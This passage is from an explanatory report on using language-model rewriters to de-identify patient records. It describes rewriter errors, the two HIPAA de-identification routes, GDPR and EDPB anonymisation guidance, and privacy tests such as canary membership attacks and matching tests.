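The changes to Daugherty's record would matter more to a cardiologist. The rewrite replaced her coronary bypass operation with a percutaneous coronary intervention, in which doctors widen an artery through a thin tube. Doctors usually do this under light sedation, but the rewrite still listed the drugs for a general anaesthetic. It also changed her age from 29 to 42, which made her heart disease less unusual, though her youth may be what a researcher would want to study. Her list of medicines shrank from 25 entries to 18.

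The small rewriter made stranger mistakes. It rewrote a normal pregnancy as an ectopic one, a dangerous condition in which the embryo grows outside the womb, and described Mirena, a contraceptive device that sits inside the womb, as an oral product.

Such errors may be acceptable in records for testing hospital software, but they are a serious problem for research on side effects or rare diseases, which depends on the unusual patients and drugs that the rewriter is instructed to change. The rewriter also treats each record separately, so one patient's records can become those of several fictional people, making it impossible to follow that patient's illness over time.

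The capability scores would detect little of this, because they measure how well a model predicts typical records and medicines. A publisher who wants to support medical research should run the intended analyses on both the original and the rewritten records, compare the results, and have a doctor check a sample for contradictions.

### The two routes under HIPAA

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits how hospitals, insurers and their contractors may share patient records. Its privacy rule does not restrict properly de-identified records. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* describes two ways to meet the rule's de-identification standard.

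Under the Safe Harbor route, the publisher removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most geographic details below the level of a state, dates more precise than a year, phone numbers, email addresses and Social Security numbers. The publisher must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

Daugherty's scrubbed record would fail Safe Harbor because it still contains her date of birth, and the plain rewrite would fail for many reasons. GPT-5.5's privacy-aware version appears to pass, since its name, address and dates are fictional, but a hospital would have to check every record. Safe Harbor generally allows diagnoses and drug names to stay. Its last category covers any other unique identifying characteristic, which might include a very rare drug, but a routine search for identifiers would miss the drug's name. Passing Safe Harbor is therefore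 little evidence that a record avoids the kind of leak the canaries measured.

The other route is Expert Determination. As worded in John D. Cook's *HIPAA De-identification Expert*, it requires an expert to find a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the expert needs no particular degree or certificate. The expert's analysis could include canary tests and attacks on the file.

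These two routes appear set to remain, since the HIPAA Privacy Rule proposal described in Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda Signaling Upcoming Health Privacy and Interoperability Updates* (2026) concerns how quickly patients get access to their own records.

### Identifiability under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no equivalent list of identifiers. Information is personal data if it relates to someone whom the holder or another person could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. Whether they are likely to use a means depends on factors such as its cost, the time it takes, the available technology and the other information they can access. For data to count as anonymous, the risk of identification must be insignificant, though it need not be zero.

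The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is the relevant text for a model fine-tuned on patient records. It treats a model as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that the model could output the data in answer to a query, whether or not the user was trying to get it. A developer who publishes the weights may have to show resistance to stronger attacks than a hospital that keeps the model for its own staff.

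The EDPB lists evidence that national authorities may consider, including filtering of the training data, differential privacy and tests against membership inference, extraction and related attacks. It warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. The list also includes regularisation, but this is weak evidence here because weight decay and dropout did little to stop the small LSTM from memorising its canary. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it can find that the developer has failed to meet its duty of accountability, even if nobody has extracted anything.

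For a rewritten dataset, the closest guidance is a draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the board adopted on 7 July 2026. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October as the end of the public consultation, so the final text may differ. The draft sets three criteria:

- No Record Isolation means that the data contain no unique combination of values relating to one person.
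- No Linkage means that nobody can match the data with other information about the same person.
- No Inference means that nobody can draw a conclusion about a particular person that depends on the data and could affect that person's rights or interests. Conclusions from general knowledge or about the whole population do not count.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If they fail any of them, the publisher must investigate further, but the data may still be anonymous. Melissa Hart's record would probably fail the first criterion, since few patients share her 28 entries. It may also fail the other two, depending on how well someone who knows Daugherty could match the record to her despite the changed age and operation, which nobody has tested.

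The draft also states that a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it, so a low average risk is not enough. It counts anonymising records as a use of personal data, so a hospital would need both a legal basis and one of the GDPR's exemptions for health data to send records to a rewriter.

Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset may be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, an approach that follows a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. A hospital that keeps the original records may have to treat the rewrites as personal data even if a research institute does not. This distinction helps less when the rewrites are published openly, because readers could include investigative journalists and the patients' relatives. A contract that forbids identifying patients can support technical protection,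 but the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal ban.

The definition of personal data has not changed. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed a revision in November 2025, partly in response to that court ruling. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes or other substitutes. The member states must still negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission.

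### Which tests could serve as evidence

The EDPB's draft describes a comparison much like the one behind differential privacy. An assessor can produce the dataset once with a patient's record and once without it. If a conclusion follows only from the version with the record, it depends on that patient's data. Membership attacks with canaries and matched controls apply the same idea to many records at once.

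The table shows how the main tests could contribute to an Expert Determination in the US or a claim of anonymity in the EU.

| Test | What it could support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy with small ε and δ | A limit on all attacks, for a model and for text sampled from it | Repeated records weaken it, and rewriting doesn't provide it |
| Membership attacks with canaries and matched controls | Resistance of a model or file to the attacks tried | A stronger attack may succeed |
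| Exposure of planted secrets | Low memorisation of one kind of secret by a model | It does not test a published file, and averages hide single leaks |
| Search for unique details, with half the records set aside | Absence of copied names, numbers and phrases from a file | It misses recognisable combinations of common details |
| Distance to closest record | Absence of wholesale copying | It misses risks to individuals |
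| Privacy scores from a judge model | A choice between rewriters | They do not measure the size of the risk |

The most useful addition for rewritten patient records would be a matching test. A tester would take a few facts that a colleague might know about a patient, such as approximate age, town and two or three illnesses, and find the rewritten record that fits them best. The hospital knows which original produced each rewrite, so the tester could count how often the best fit came from the right patient. The tester would also repeat the search for patients whose records are not in the file, to see how convincing a false match can look.

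That control matters legally as well as statistically. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone uses a dataset to try to work out the salary of every employee in a large organisation and gets one right, but can't tell which. The board does not count this as a successful identification, but it would count even one correct salary if the person could tell which it was.
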